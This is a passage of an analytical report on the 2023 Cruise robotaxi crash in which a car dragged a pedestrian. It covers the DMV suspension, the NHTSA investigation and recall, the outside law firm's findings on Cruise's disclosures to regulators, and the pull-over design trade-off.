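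Cruise acknowledged the dragging in its 30-Day Report only after GM pressed it to. Bleich, who had not reviewed the earlier reports, asked for the first one after speaking to GM and told staff that the priority was "to be complete and accurate". Rubenstein argued that the report did not need to mention the dragging, because Cruise was about to describe it in a recall report. Bleich overruled him after further urging from GM. Smith points out that Quinn Emanuel, which was working for both companies, does not name or quote anyone on GM's side of these discussions.

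When Cruise filed the report on 3 November, it had added one sentence to say that the car then tried to pull over out of traffic, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary". The sentence omitted the distance and the fact that the pedestrian was under the car. Its wording closely matched that of the recall report Cruise had submitted the day before.

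## The permit suspension and the recall

On 24 October 2023 the DMV sent Cruise two orders that took its driverless cars off California's roads immediately. The department had received the Full Video eleven days earlier.

### What the DMV suspended, and why

The California DMV suspended two of Cruise's three automated vehicle permits, one for driverless service to the public and one for testing without a driver. It left the third in force, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), so Cruise could keep testing with a safety driver behind the wheel, ready to take over.

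Each order cited one provision about safety and one about disclosure, all from Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations.

| Permit | Status after 24 October | Safety provision | Disclosure provision | Time to request a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Suspended | §228.20(b)(6) | §228.20(b)(3) | 5 days |
| Driverless testing | Suspended | §227.42(c) | §227.42(b)(5) | 60 days |
| Testing with a safety driver | In force | None cited | None cited | Not applicable |

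The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit based its safety ground entirely on the car's second movement, when it pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. The department wrote that this "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". It inferred that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and determined that they were "not safe for the public's operation". The order did not criticise the first impact or the car's acceleration towards the crosswalk, or mention the stalled cars of the previous summer.

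The car had been operating under the deployment permit, so suspending the driverless testing permit required a separate justification. The California DMV (2023) reasoned that the test cars might behave the same way, and that running them before it had judged their safety posed "an unreasonable risk to the public". Cruise's recall soon supported this reasoning, since it covered the driverless software in general.

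The disclosure ground is harder to assess. Section 228.20(b)(3) applies when a manufacturer "has misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology, but the DMV accused Cruise of an "omission" rather than a false statement. It said the omission, at the meeting of 3 October, hindered its ability to evaluate the cars. The testing rule fits that charge better because it expressly covers any "act or omission" that makes testing an unreasonable risk. Cruise could have argued that silence is not misrepresentation, and the DMV could have answered that presenting a crash to a regulator but leaving out how it ended gives a false picture of the car's safety, whatever the presenter intended.

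The safety ground did not depend on that argument, or on which video Cruise had played. Nobody disputed that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and nine days later Cruise reported a defect in the software responsible. The DMV's case for urgency was weaker, because it invoked a rule for cases where safety requires immediate suspension but had let the cars run for eleven days after receiving the footage. It may have needed the time to investigate, but it did not explain the delay in the orders.

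To get the permits back, Cruise had to show the DMV that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". The orders did not specify a technical test or an end date. The DMV said it had given Cruise the steps for reinstatement and would not approve an application until the company had met its requirements. A software fix alone would probably not have been enough, because one of the deficiencies was Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging.

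Cruise could also contest the orders. If it requested a hearing on the deployment permit, the DMV had to hold one within 21 days, but both suspensions would stay in effect in the meantime. Cruise does not appear to have requested a hearing, so the DMV's reading of "misrepresented" probably went untested.

### Cruise's answer

Cruise disputed the charge of concealment the same day. Its spokesperson Hannah Lindow told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV "the complete video multiple times" at a meeting on 3 October. The DMV stood by its order. That Friday the California Highway Patrol, which had also attended the meeting, said it agreed with the DMV's account.

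A DMV spokesperson also told CalMatters that NHTSA had alerted the department to the second movement. NHTSA had learned of it from the recording Cruise uploaded to the agency on the afternoon of 3 October, but Cruise had not told the DMV about it.

Cruise wrote in its blog post of 24 October that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward "approximately 20 feet". This was apparently the company's first public acknowledgement of the dragging, more than two weeks after it had declined to confirm it to Forbes. In the post, which Kong attached to her declaration, Cruise explained the pull-over as an attempt "to avoid causing further road safety issues" and noted that California required its cars to achieve a minimal risk condition. California did require this, but the requirement did not force the car to move, since Cruise itself listed an immediate stop among the ways of meeting it.

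Cruise also called the crash an "exceedingly rare event". It wrote that the standard test scenarios used by NHTSA, the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP and the US insurers' safety institute did not include such a crash, and that it had not encountered these circumstances together in millions of miles of driving and simulation. This is a reasonable defence of the first impact, which followed an unusual chain of events, but a weaker one of the dragging. By Cruise's own description, those scenarios test how a system performs when a collision is imminent, while the DMV's complaint was about what the car did after the collision.

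The post also undercuts the claim of surprise. Cruise said that its simulations already varied a pedestrian's position, "including lying in various positions on the ground", so its engineers had thought about people lying in the road. They seem to have given less attention to what the car should do after hitting one, although Cruise promised that future simulations would help the car decide whether to "pull over safely or stay in place".

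### The loss of the passenger service

CalMatters reported that the DMV's orders grounded about 150 robotaxis in San Francisco and that the CPUC suspended Cruise's passenger service the same day. Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers under its remaining DMV permit, but the CPUC's suspension barred it from carrying passengers in them.

Terrie Prosper, a CPUC spokesperson, told CalMatters that the two agencies had made their decisions separately. However, the CPUC's ruling of 1 December said Cruise had lost its authority to carry passengers in driverless cars because of the DMV's suspension, under a rule the CPUC had adopted in 2020. The two accounts would be consistent if the rule ended the driverless service automatically and the CPUC decided for itself to stop passenger rides with safety drivers. The CPUC added that it could still suspend or revoke Cruise's permit if the DMV lifted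 its suspension. A return to paid service therefore depended on both agencies, and the CPUC was also considering penalties.

Cruise at first announced a pause only in San Francisco, according to ITS International's *Cruise 'pauses' driverless operations in San Francisco* (2023). On 26 October it stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Phoenix and Austin. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the wider pause to a new estimate of the risk, the DMV's decision and a wish to improve trust in the cities where the company operated. Cruise called the pause proactive. That is fair for the other cities, but in San Francisco the police could already impound any Cruise car operating under a suspended permit.

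Vogt resigned as chief executive on 19 November. GM named Mo Elshenawy, Cruise's head of engineering, and Craig Glidden, GM's general counsel, as co-presidents, according to Sustainable Tech Partner. Glidden's appointment put a GM executive in joint charge of a company that GM had largely left to run itself.

On 13 December Cruise dismissed nine more executives, including Gil West, the chief operating officer, and the heads of legal affairs (Lynch 2023, *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens*). TechSpot's *Troubled Cruise lays off about a quarter of its workforce* also names Jeff Bleich and David Estrada, who had led the legal and government affairs teams that dealt with regulators. West had joined Vogt in deciding to keep the fleet running on 3 October.

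Quinn Emanuel finished its report six weeks after the dismissals. But the firm had been giving the boards of Cruise and GM spoken summaries as it worked, according to the report in Cruise's filing, so the directors may have had its evidence when they acted. Cruise publicly explained the dismissals by saying it needed new leadership to rebuild trust and meet its standards of safety and integrity.

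The next day Cruise cut about 900 jobs, 24 per cent of its workforce of 3,800. Most were in operations, and the company largely spared its engineers, BNN Bloomberg reported. With the driverless fleet parked, Cruise needed far fewer people to run the service. Laid-off staff stayed on the payroll until 12 February and could receive up to eight more weeks of severance pay, according to KTVZ's *GM self-driving arm Cruise is laying off 24% of its workforce* (2023).

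GM had already told investors in late November that it would spend substantially less on Cruise in 2024. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, still spoke of a slower expansion "when operations resume", so GM was not yet publicly planning to close the service.

### The federal investigation into pedestrian safety

On 16 October, eight days before the suspension, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE23018), the first formal stage of a defect investigation. The agency was examining whether Cruise's cars drove with appropriate caution around pedestrians.

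NHTSA's opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2023), lists four incidents. Cruise had reported two of them, both crashes that injured pedestrians, including the one on 2 October. The other two came from videos on public websites that showed Cruise cars encroaching on people in or entering the road.

Cruise counted the 2 October crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, but the second injury report casts doubt on that. It has a lower serial number than the report on the crash, so Cruise had probably filed it earlier. Cruise may have been leaving out minor injuries or cars with a safety driver, but its figure is still questionable.

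NHTSA widened its inquiry after Cruise filed its recall report. In *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), sent on 27 November, the agency cited a third crash report and a complaint, and said it had learned of multiple similar incidents from local authorities and the media. It now asked about the cars' behaviour after collisions as well as before them.

NHTSA asked Cruise why the car had moved again with the pedestrian beneath it. It also asked whether Cruise's design requirements before the crash had covered what a car should do after hitting a vulnerable road user, whether Cruise had ever tested the software's response to someone under the car, and whether the car had kept a sufficient safety margin given the danger developing in the next lane. Cruise had until 8 January 2024 to answer.

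NHTSA closed the evaluation on 14 January 2025. Its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), contains totals but no answers to those questions. Cruise had identified 2,759 reports about avoiding pedestrians or about the cars' general behaviour after collisions, and 1,113 of them involved a conflict with a pedestrian. That figure is not a count of dangerous failures, because NHTSA's definition of a conflict included near misses that only one party perceived. Five of the incidents were collisions with pedestrians, and three of those caused injuries.

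According to NHTSA, the Cruise car took avoiding action in all five collisions but could not avoid the pedestrian. On 2 October, that action began a quarter of a second before impact and slowed the car by half a mile an hour. NHTSA's finding is limited reassurance because a car can brake or swerve at the last moment and still have approached too fast, the concern that had prompted the investigation.

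NHTSA closed the case because Cruise had recalled the software and had since stopped operating, with no version of its automated driving system left on public roads. These were practical reasons to close it, but the original question of how cautiously the cars drove before a collision remains open, because the recall addressed only what they did after one.

### What Cruise recalled

Cruise submitted its defect report on 2 November 2023. The federal form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), is dated 7 November, and NHTSA published the recall notice the next day. The recall covered 950 units of the driverless software, and Cruise estimated that all of them had the defect. The affected versions dated from 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023.

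Cruise said the defect was in the collision detection system, which could in certain circumstances make the car try to pull over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". Cruise gave the example of a car that had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground ahead of it.

Cruise's definition of the defect covers more than the sequence on 2 October. It does not require another car to have hit the pedestrian first, so it could also cover someone who had fallen in the road. But it is vague on the main point, because Cruise did not say when pulling over was the desired response. It also covers fewer faults than Exponent later identified. Cruise left out the map error, without which the car should have stayed where it was, and treated the first impact as background rather than as part of the defect.

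The remedy was a software update. Cruise said that a car with the update "would have remained stationary during the October 2 incident" but did not explain how. The update might have made the system better at locating an impact, or it might have made the car stay still when the location was uncertain. The second approach would protect people in more situations but would also leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor collisions.

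Cruise also did not say whether the update could detect a person underneath the car, a capability its engineers had discussed as a "hot fix" on 3 October. Without it, the car would still have depended on classifying the collision correctly the first time. Cruise's claim that the updated car would have stayed still is plausible, since the company had the data to replay the crash in simulation. NHTSA repeated the claim when it closed its investigation but did not describe any test of it.

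The recall removed no cars from the road because the driverless fleet had already stopped operating. Cruise or GM owned every car, so there were no customers to notify. Cruise had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before service resumed. The company said it would probably issue more recalls, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

### How often could it happen again?

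Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out whether the problem could recur. It finished this review on 23 October, the day before the suspension. On 26 October it concluded that the defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. This estimate appears in the report that Cruise attached to the federal form but not on the form itself, where the chronology ends at 23 October.

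The range is wide, and Cruise did not publish the method behind it. It can still be used to test Vogt's description of the crash as an "edge case". The expected number of such collisions in a year is the miles the fleet drives that year divided by the average number of miles between collisions.

Cruise's driverless mileage has to be estimated. The company reported over 600,000 driverless miles in December 2022 and "over 5 million miles of driving" in October 2023. The second figure presumably counts only driverless miles, because Cruise's total with safety drivers was already close to five million in 2022. If so, the fleet drove roughly 4.4 million driverless miles in ten months, or about 5 million a year.

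The table compares that pace with two larger amounts of driving. The second row assumes that all 950 units worked as busy taxis and each drove 50,000 miles a year, or 137 miles a day. The third row uses a forecast that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030, which Barra repeated in June 2023, according to Insurance Journal. At an assumed fare of $5 a mile, Cruise would need 10 billion paid miles a year to earn that much.

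| Driving | Miles a year | If one per 10 million miles | If one per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's approximate pace in 2023 | 5 million | One every 2 years | One every 20 years |
| 950 busy taxis | 47.5 million | About 5 a year | One every 2 years |
| Enough to earn $50 billion at $5 a mile | 10 billion | 1,000 a year | 100 a year |

The last row shows how much the meaning of "rare" depends on the size of the fleet. It is not a prediction, since Cruise would surely have corrected the software long before its fleet reached that size. A driver who covered 10,000 miles a year would have such a collision at most once every thousand years, on average. But every driverless Cruise car ran software with the same defect, so the company had to count the whole fleet's miles together.

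The estimate gives some support to Vogt's decision on 3 October not to ground the fleet. If such collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in *M* miles is 1 − e^(−*M*/*D*), where *D* is the average distance between them. At 5 million miles a year, the fleet would have driven about 290,000 miles in the three weeks before the suspension, so the chance of another such collision in that time was about 0.3 to 3 per cent.

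Even 3 per cent may have been too high, because a person could be badly hurt and Cruise could have removed the risk by parking the cars. Vogt also made the decision more than three weeks before the company produced this estimate.

The crash is some evidence that the higher rate is closer to the truth. In 5 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision is about 39 per cent if they happen every 10 million miles, but only about 5 per cent if they happen every 100 million, the optimistic end of the range. One event cannot settle the rate, and Cruise may already have taken this one into account.

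Cruise could not have relied on road driving to find the defect. By the same formula, a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between such collisions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. That is 30 million miles at the higher rate and 300 million at the lower one, and Cruise had driven 5 million. Its engineers would have had to find it by deliberately testing what the car did after it hit someone on the ground.

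## What the independent investigation found

Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, proposed an outside investigation on 24 October 2023, the day the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. David Estrada, the head of government affairs, wanted Cruise to stand by its claim that it had shown the DMV the full video. Bleich replied, in messages that Quinn Emanuel's report reproduces, that this fight would be hard to win because the DMV had credibility and nobody would trust Cruise's employees. He suggested an outside firm, "since otherwise there is no basis for people to believe us". Estrada agreed and hoped to prove that the DMV had made a false statement.

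Quinn Emanuel started work the next day, so the review began partly to help Cruise win its argument with the DMV. Three months later, the firm wrote that the DMV's complaint about Cruise's silence was "not without justification".

### How the two firms worked

Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise, its holding company and a GM subsidiary. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise paid for the work.

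The clients asked whether Cruise had failed on 3 October to tell the DMV about the pull-over, and whether it had shown NHTSA the complete video or told the agency about the dragging. They also asked about the CPUC's accusation that Cruise had withheld information and then misled the public about its cooperation. The CPUC made that accusation on 1 December, so the assignment evidently grew. Quinn Emanuel added Cruise's dealings with the press to the inquiry, because the effort to correct news coverage had shaped what Cruise told officials. Smith takes this to mean that the firm went beyond its instructions, and approves of its doing so.

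Cruise gave the lawyers unlimited access to its staff and records. They interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, some more than once, and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages. Where memories differed, they weighed the evidence and relied most on what people had written at the time. This was sensible because the employees knew by the time of the interviews what was at stake. But it works less well for what people said and did not write down, including most of what happened in the briefings.

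Cruise gave Exponent the narrower job of finding out why the car hit the pedestrian and why it moved again afterwards. Exponent's engineers inspected the car, examined the recorded data in Cruise's own viewing software and met Cruise's engineers many times. Exponent calls its analysis independent, but says it "cannot guarantee the accuracy or completeness" of what Cruise supplied.

Quinn Emanuel describes its work as an "internal review". It wrote the report for the boards of Cruise and GM and marked every page as privileged and confidential. On 12 January 2024 Robert Mason, an administrative law judge at the CPUC, ordered Cruise to attach the report to a settlement motion due by 30 January. Cruise filed it publicly on 25 January "in the interest of timely disclosure", with Exponent's report as an appendix, and announced the release of "Third-Party Findings" in a blog post that day. Cruise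 chose the date, but the judge's order had already made it hard to keep the report private. GM and Cruise also stood to gain from publishing it. Welch describes the release as a crucial step towards getting the robotaxis back on the road, because the companies needed to repair relations with California.

### What Quinn Emanuel concluded

The law firm's first conclusion is that the Cruise employees who briefed officials on 3 October "knew or should have known" about the dragging. Cruise staff had discussed it at two early meetings, which together had 109 named attendees, plus others in five conference rooms.

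The words "should have known" matter because some of the people who briefed officials said they had not heard about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel treats their accounts inconsistently. It writes that Bleich "claims" he was unaware of the dragging when it describes the DMV briefing. It then states as fact in its conclusions, without offering new evidence, that he and Prashanthi Raman, the vice-president for global government affairs, went into briefings without knowing. If Bleich and Raman did not know about the dragging, they cannot have concealed it in those briefings, so the firm should have explained why it believed them.

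The report also concludes that Cruise's disclosure was inadequate, whichever video the DMV saw. The lawyers call the argument over the video "beside the point", because Cruise should have explained the pull-over and the dragging in every meeting. A regulator responsible for safety needs all the important facts about a crash, and a company should not leave officials to find them in a recording. Once the video began to freeze, Cruise's staff also had reason to think the officials had missed something.

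Quinn Emanuel also rejects ignorance as an excuse for the rest of the day. Cruise's engineers presented their full analysis shortly after noon to an audience that included the chief executive, the chief operating officer, and senior legal and government affairs staff. The firm thinks the government affairs staff should then have called NHTSA and the DMV to correct the agencies' understanding of the crash.

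The firm blames these failures on poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that Cruise had misunderstood its obligations to the government and the public. It writes that there was "no captain of the ship". Matt Wood, an engineer, was the only person who attended all four video briefings, and nobody senior took charge of what the officials needed to be told. The firm thinks Cruise's senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have done this instead of leaving it to Wood.

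After the suspension, chief executive Kyle Vogt wrote that he was "very much struggling" with his team's failure to volunteer the second movement. He remembered getting "inconsistent reports as to what was shared". Quinn Emanuel takes this as a sign that Cruise's top leaders had not been involved and were trying to work out afterwards what had happened. But the firm also mentions in a footnote that Vogt attended an internal debrief about the DMV meeting on 3 October, before the day's last briefing. The debrief gave him an early chance to ask what the DMV had been told, and the firm does not report what he heard.

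Estrada's remarks about the city's transport agency and the complaints about NHTSA's investigation are good evidence of the "us versus them" attitude. The firm also writes that the response reflected weaknesses that existed before the crash, but both of its examples come from the handling of this crash. People who spoke to Welch anonymously said that Vogt had told staff to stand up to regulators as Elon Musk does, and that he was determined to establish the service across the country before Waymo did. If they are right, the attitude came from the top and was older than the crash.

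### Did Cruise intend to mislead its regulators?

Quinn Emanuel's best-known finding is that the evidence "reviewed to date does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees intentionally sought to mislead regulators. This leaves open the possibility that they did. The firm also makes a stronger claim, that Cruise intended to disclose the dragging by playing the Full Video and that its employees tried to do so in good faith.

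The lawyers find it implausible that Cruise was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV, mainly because it sent the Full Video to NHTSA on 3 October and showed it repeatedly to city officials the same afternoon. They reason that agencies talk to each other, and the DMV did learn of the second movement from another agency. They also rely on the team's choice of the longest recording for the NHTSA call.

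This is strong evidence against a company-wide plan that morning to conceal the dragging, but weaker evidence of what individuals intended. Applying it to individuals assumes that Cruise acted in concert, and the firm's chief criticism is that it did not. A decision by the people dealing with NHTSA is little evidence of what a colleague intended towards the DMV. It is better evidence of the intentions of Wood and deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick, who attended both briefings.

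The upload to NHTSA is also weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because Cruise was responding to a federal regulator's request that it would have found hard to refuse. NHTSA had asked for video that morning before the call, and sent a link for uploading it as the call ended. Cruise's prompt response does count in its favour.

The finding is least convincing for the period after the briefings. Quinn Emanuel accepts that there is some evidence that employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, but writes that this does not establish intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is right, but it leaves open what people intended later, once they knew that officials had missed it. Fenrick wrote at 12:13 p.m. that no regulator had noticed the second movement. Someone who knows that a regulator has misunderstood a crash and decides not to correct the mistake is misleading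 the regulator, even if they did not plan the misunderstanding.

Fenrick may have had an innocent reason for her silence, since she could have expected the uploaded video to inform NHTSA. That would not explain her silence toward the DMV, which had no copy for another ten days. The messages show that she knew but not why she let the matter rest, so Quinn Emanuel's limited claim still holds, but only barely.

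On 24 October, Bleich told Vogt that he did not know of any deliberate decision by the people who gave the briefings. But when he had asked colleagues what they had shared and when, their accounts had muddled dates and missing details. "I don't know if this is deliberate," he wrote, or whether people were having trouble remembering. Quinn Emanuel quotes the message to show how little Cruise's leaders knew, but does not say whether his question was resolved.

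The evidence does not fully support the claim that Cruise staff intended to disclose the dragging. By the law firm's own account, several people in the briefings did not know about it, so they cannot have intended to disclose it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's first written report to NHTSA. The form asked for post-crash details, but two lawyers who knew about the dragging reviewed a draft that left it out. Cruise later admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report.

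Quinn Emanuel calls the impression that Cruise gave the media "untrue and inappropriate" but makes no finding on whether it was intentional. Smith thinks it was, and says the law firm was "pulling its punches".

### How the press summarised the finding

Some news summaries made the finding on intent sound more definite than it was. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) has a literally accurate headline, but a reader could easily think the report also cleared Cruise of deceiving the press. Welch wrote that the report "concludes that Cruise officials didn't intentionally deceive regulators", when it found only that intent had not been proven.

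The same article is also unfair to the companies in places. It implies that regulators received the video only in the weeks after the briefings, although NHTSA had it within hours. Its headline says GM admitted to "numerous" failings, but that word comes from Quinn Emanuel's description of Cruise, and the law firm did not criticize GM.

Smith worries that coverage has reduced the case to "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian." That description leaves out the driver who hit her and fled, so he considers it as incomplete as Cruise's first public statement.

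### What the two firms left out

Smith points out that the law firm, Quinn Emanuel, quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but reports none of GM's and very little of the communication between the two companies. Since GM pressed Cruise to acknowledge the dragging in its third report to NHTSA, it is reasonable to ask when GM learned of the dragging and what it did in October.

GM may also have known about some of the weaknesses earlier. Welch, citing unnamed sources, reports that GM executives pressed Cruise before the crash on whether its processes were robust enough, and that Vogt dismissed their concerns. One of those executives was Craig Glidden, who later moved from GM to help run Cruise and signed the filing that made the report public. An investigation of GM's oversight would have had to examine his role in that oversight, and GM was one of the firm's clients.

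Because this was an internal review, the lawyers did not interview any public officials. They weighed DMV officials' recollections of the 3 October briefing against those of Cruise employees without speaking to anyone from the DMV.

Quinn Emanuel also did not interview some of the people closest to the crash, including four contractors from the scene and the two remote assistance operators. The firm writes that these interviews were not essential to the accuracy of its report. But in its recommendations, it calls remote assistance operators "a valuable resource" for establishing the facts and criticises Cruise for not speaking to them sooner.

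Quinn Emanuel was still reviewing documents when it signed the report, and warned that it might have to change its findings. Smith calls this warning particularly prudent, given that Cruise had failed to correct its own statements.

The largest gap is the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, which Quinn Emanuel left to people with engineering expertise. Exponent, which had that expertise, excluded Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology" from its work. So neither firm examined how Cruise came to approve software that could move a car after a collision it had misjudged, or whether Vogt was right to keep the fleet running the next day. Koopman, who draws on both reports for his own analysis, agrees with Quinn Emanuel that Cruise's culture contributed to its trouble with regulators, but argues that the company also needed fundamental changes to its technology, operating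 procedures and crisis response.

Smith is harsher about Exponent, which he describes as "known for working with defendants". He accepts that its report probably contains information Cruise regards as proprietary, but he sees no benefit in hiding details such as the number of exterior camera views, which Cruise had blacked out. He thinks the redactions show that Cruise was still deciding what the public deserves to know.

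Cruise paid both firms, but that does not make their findings wrong. Quinn Emanuel printed messages that badly embarrassed Cruise, including Fenrick's, and a firm that only wanted to please its client would have left them out. But 11 employees who had been directly or indirectly involved in the briefings had left Cruise by then, so much of the blame fell on people who no longer worked there. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating at the time, and a report that blamed former managers and found no proof of intent was close to the best result Cruise and GM could have hoped for. That is a reason to check the firm's reasoning against the messages it quotes, which are the most valuable part of the report.

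### What the law firm told Cruise to change

Quinn Emanuel made recommendations to the two boards during its investigation, and the boards had already acted on some by removing much of Cruise's senior leadership in December. The table groups the final report's main recommendations by the failure each one addresses.

| Failure | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Nobody led the response, and the war room had over 200 people | A small crisis team with a clear leader, kept in place until the crisis is over |
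| Separate teams briefed officials without a shared account of the facts | A permanent regulatory team from several departments, reporting to the chief executive with board oversight |
| Staff saw regulators as adversaries | Regular training, the hiring of former senior officials, and the removal of any "recalcitrant employee", however senior |
| Facts from the scene and from Arizona reached leaders late or not at all | A revised response plan, and investigators on Cruise's own staff to gather facts quickly |
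| Two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging | Approval of each report by a safety chief or senior engineer and by a regulatory lawyer, with prompt amendments as new facts emerge |

The last recommendation is the most specific, and only part of it is new. The firm criticises Cruise for giving a paralegal the main responsibility for these reports with little legal oversight. That explains the second report, which no lawyer appears to have checked. But Fenrick approved the first one knowing about the dragging, so a lawyer's approval alone would not have prevented the omission. An engineer's approval might have. Wood had described the second movement almost eleven hours before Cruise filed the report, but he did not have to approve it. The duty to amend would also have helped, by requiring Cruise to correct the report without waiting for the next deadline.

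All the recommendations deal with how Cruise gathers and shares information. They don't cover who should decide whether to ground the fleet or what a car should do after a collision, so Cruise could have followed them all without changing its cars' pull-over rule. Both omissions follow from the limits the investigating firm set for itself.

### Cruise's reply

Cruise accepted the conclusions and recommendations and said that it "fell woefully short" (Hill, 2024, *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*). In a statement quoted in Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the pedestrian's injuries and for breaching the trust of regulators, the media and the public. This was a clear change from October, when Cruise insisted that it had shared information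 proactively.

Smith objects to the language of restoring trust, which Quinn Emanuel also uses. He argues that it implies Cruise had once earned trust and confuses how people see a company with how the company behaves.

Vogt did not respond to Welch's request for comment, but he had answered part of the criticism in a phone call with the DMV's director on the morning of the suspension. According to Estrada, Vogt said that Cruise had focused on showing that a human driver caused the crash. He accepted that, in hindsight, Cruise should have paid proper attention to the car's second movement, and he took responsibility on the company's behalf.

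GM responded by taking closer control of Cruise. It had wanted Cruise to keep a start-up culture, according to people who spoke to Welch, but by January GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was chairing Cruise's board and another GM director was its vice-chairman.

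## Was the pull-over rule at fault, or the facts it was given?

Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent asked whether a driverless car should be able to pull over on its own after it may have hit someone. In public, people have blamed the car's reading of the collision, the rule it applied to that reading, or Cruise's decision to run the car with nobody in it.

### A sound rule with a wrong input

The best defence of the rule is that it would have made the car do an emergency stop and stay where it was if the collision detection system had recorded a frontal impact with a person. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise's recall treated a pedestrian on the ground in the car's path as a case for staying put. On this view, the engineers had understood the danger, and the car moved only because its software got the pedestrian's location wrong.

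Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) summarises Exponent's analysis in much the same way. It lists three errors, about where the woman was, which part of the car hit her and where the car was. The last was really the map error, but all three are errors of fact, so they don't show that the pull-over rule itself was bad.

The trouble with this defence is that the misreading had a systematic cause. The car's own body blocked the lidar's view close by, so the software had its worst information about a person lying against the bumper or under the car, where moving the car would do the most harm. A rule that depends on a measurement has to allow for the measurement's likely errors, and this rule relied on the person's location when the sensors were least able to detect it.

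### A rule that acted on one reading

Koopman calls it a "problematic strategy" to program a car to move after any impact that might have involved a pedestrian. He stresses that a person had decided that moving after a side impact was acceptable. The software had treated the object it struck as a vulnerable road user. In his longer paper, he writes that letting a car move by itself after that seems "a poor system-level safety approach".

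At a minimum, he says, the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be "unambiguous before any vehicle movement is attempted". He also thinks it unwise, while the technology is so immature, to let a car move after an injury without input from a human driver or a very fast response from a remote one. Because he ties this objection to the technology's immaturity, it leaves room for a future system that could make the judgement alone.

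Koopman's objection would hold even if the software had been right that the impact was on the side. A person knocked down by a car's side can still fall with a leg in front of the rear wheel, so knowing where the contact began does little to establish where the person ended up.

In its January 2024 summary, Cruise wrote that the car had determined that the collision was "a side impact with the pedestrian". This suggests that the rule allowed a pull-over even after contact with a person, although Cruise chose that wording months after the crash. Exponent's report doesn't settle the question because parts of it are redacted.

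On the day of the suspension, Cruise said in a statement quoted by The Autopian that the car tried to pull over "because it detected a collision". A human driver who has hit a person should stay where they are instead. California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to stop immediately at the scene if a collision injures somebody (section 20001), but at the nearest place that will not impede traffic if it damages only property (section 20002).

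Cruise's two responses roughly matched those two duties. But a careful driver who doesn't know whether anyone is hurt gets out and looks before moving the car, and Cruise's software had no equivalent step.

### Why pull over at all?

A rule that forbade all movement after contact would create many hazards by leaving cars stopped in traffic lanes, even though most collisions leave nobody under the car. If a robotaxi clips a parked car's mirror and then waits in the lane for a recovery crew, it exposes other drivers to a second collision and may hold up an ambulance.

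The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future* describes the first robotaxi ride of Alyssa Guevara, a student at the University of San Francisco. The car moved into the opposite lane to get around a double-parked vehicle, then stopped, and an oncoming fire truck could not get through. Guevara and her friend had to use the car's communication system to reach an operator.

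NHTSA investigated immobilised cars using data from Cruise and five other operators, and concluded that the risk was "heavily dependent" on where the car had stopped. It also considered how visible the car was, since the hazard lights came on automatically. A car stopped with its lights flashing on a slow city street is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but it is much more dangerous just past a bend on a fast road.

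Koopman accepts that getting out of the lane quickly is desirable, and says he can imagine how criticism of stranded cars might have led to Cruise's design. But after a collision, he wants the car to wait briefly for remote assistance, "regardless of public pressure to minimize road disruptions".

### The cost of waiting and the cost of moving

A simple comparison shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *p* be the chance that someone is trapped under the car, *H* the added harm if the car then moves, and *B* the cost of staying put when nobody is trapped. Moving is the worse choice when

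*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *B*

The drawback of waiting counts only when nobody is trapped, because a car with someone underneath has to stay for the rescuers anyway. The same condition can be written as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), so the car should stay still when the chance that someone is trapped is above that fraction.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Blocking an ordinary city lane counts as a harm of 1, and dragging someone counts as a harm of 1,000.

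| Invented situation | *p* | *H* | *B* | *p* · *H* | (1 − *p*) · *B* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible contact with a person, city street | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.99 | Wait |
| The same contact, with a fire engine stuck behind | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | Almost equal |
| The same contact, on a fast road in poor visibility | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 19.8 | Move |
| Light contact with a parked car, city street | 0.05% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | About 1 | Move |

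With the values in the first row, the car should stay still whenever the chance of a trapped person is above about 0.1 per cent. On the fast road, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. The right choice depends on the street and on what the car has hit, so neither "always pull over" nor "never move" can be right everywhere. Someone who thought dragging a person was only 50 times as bad as blocking a lane would let the car move in the first row as well.

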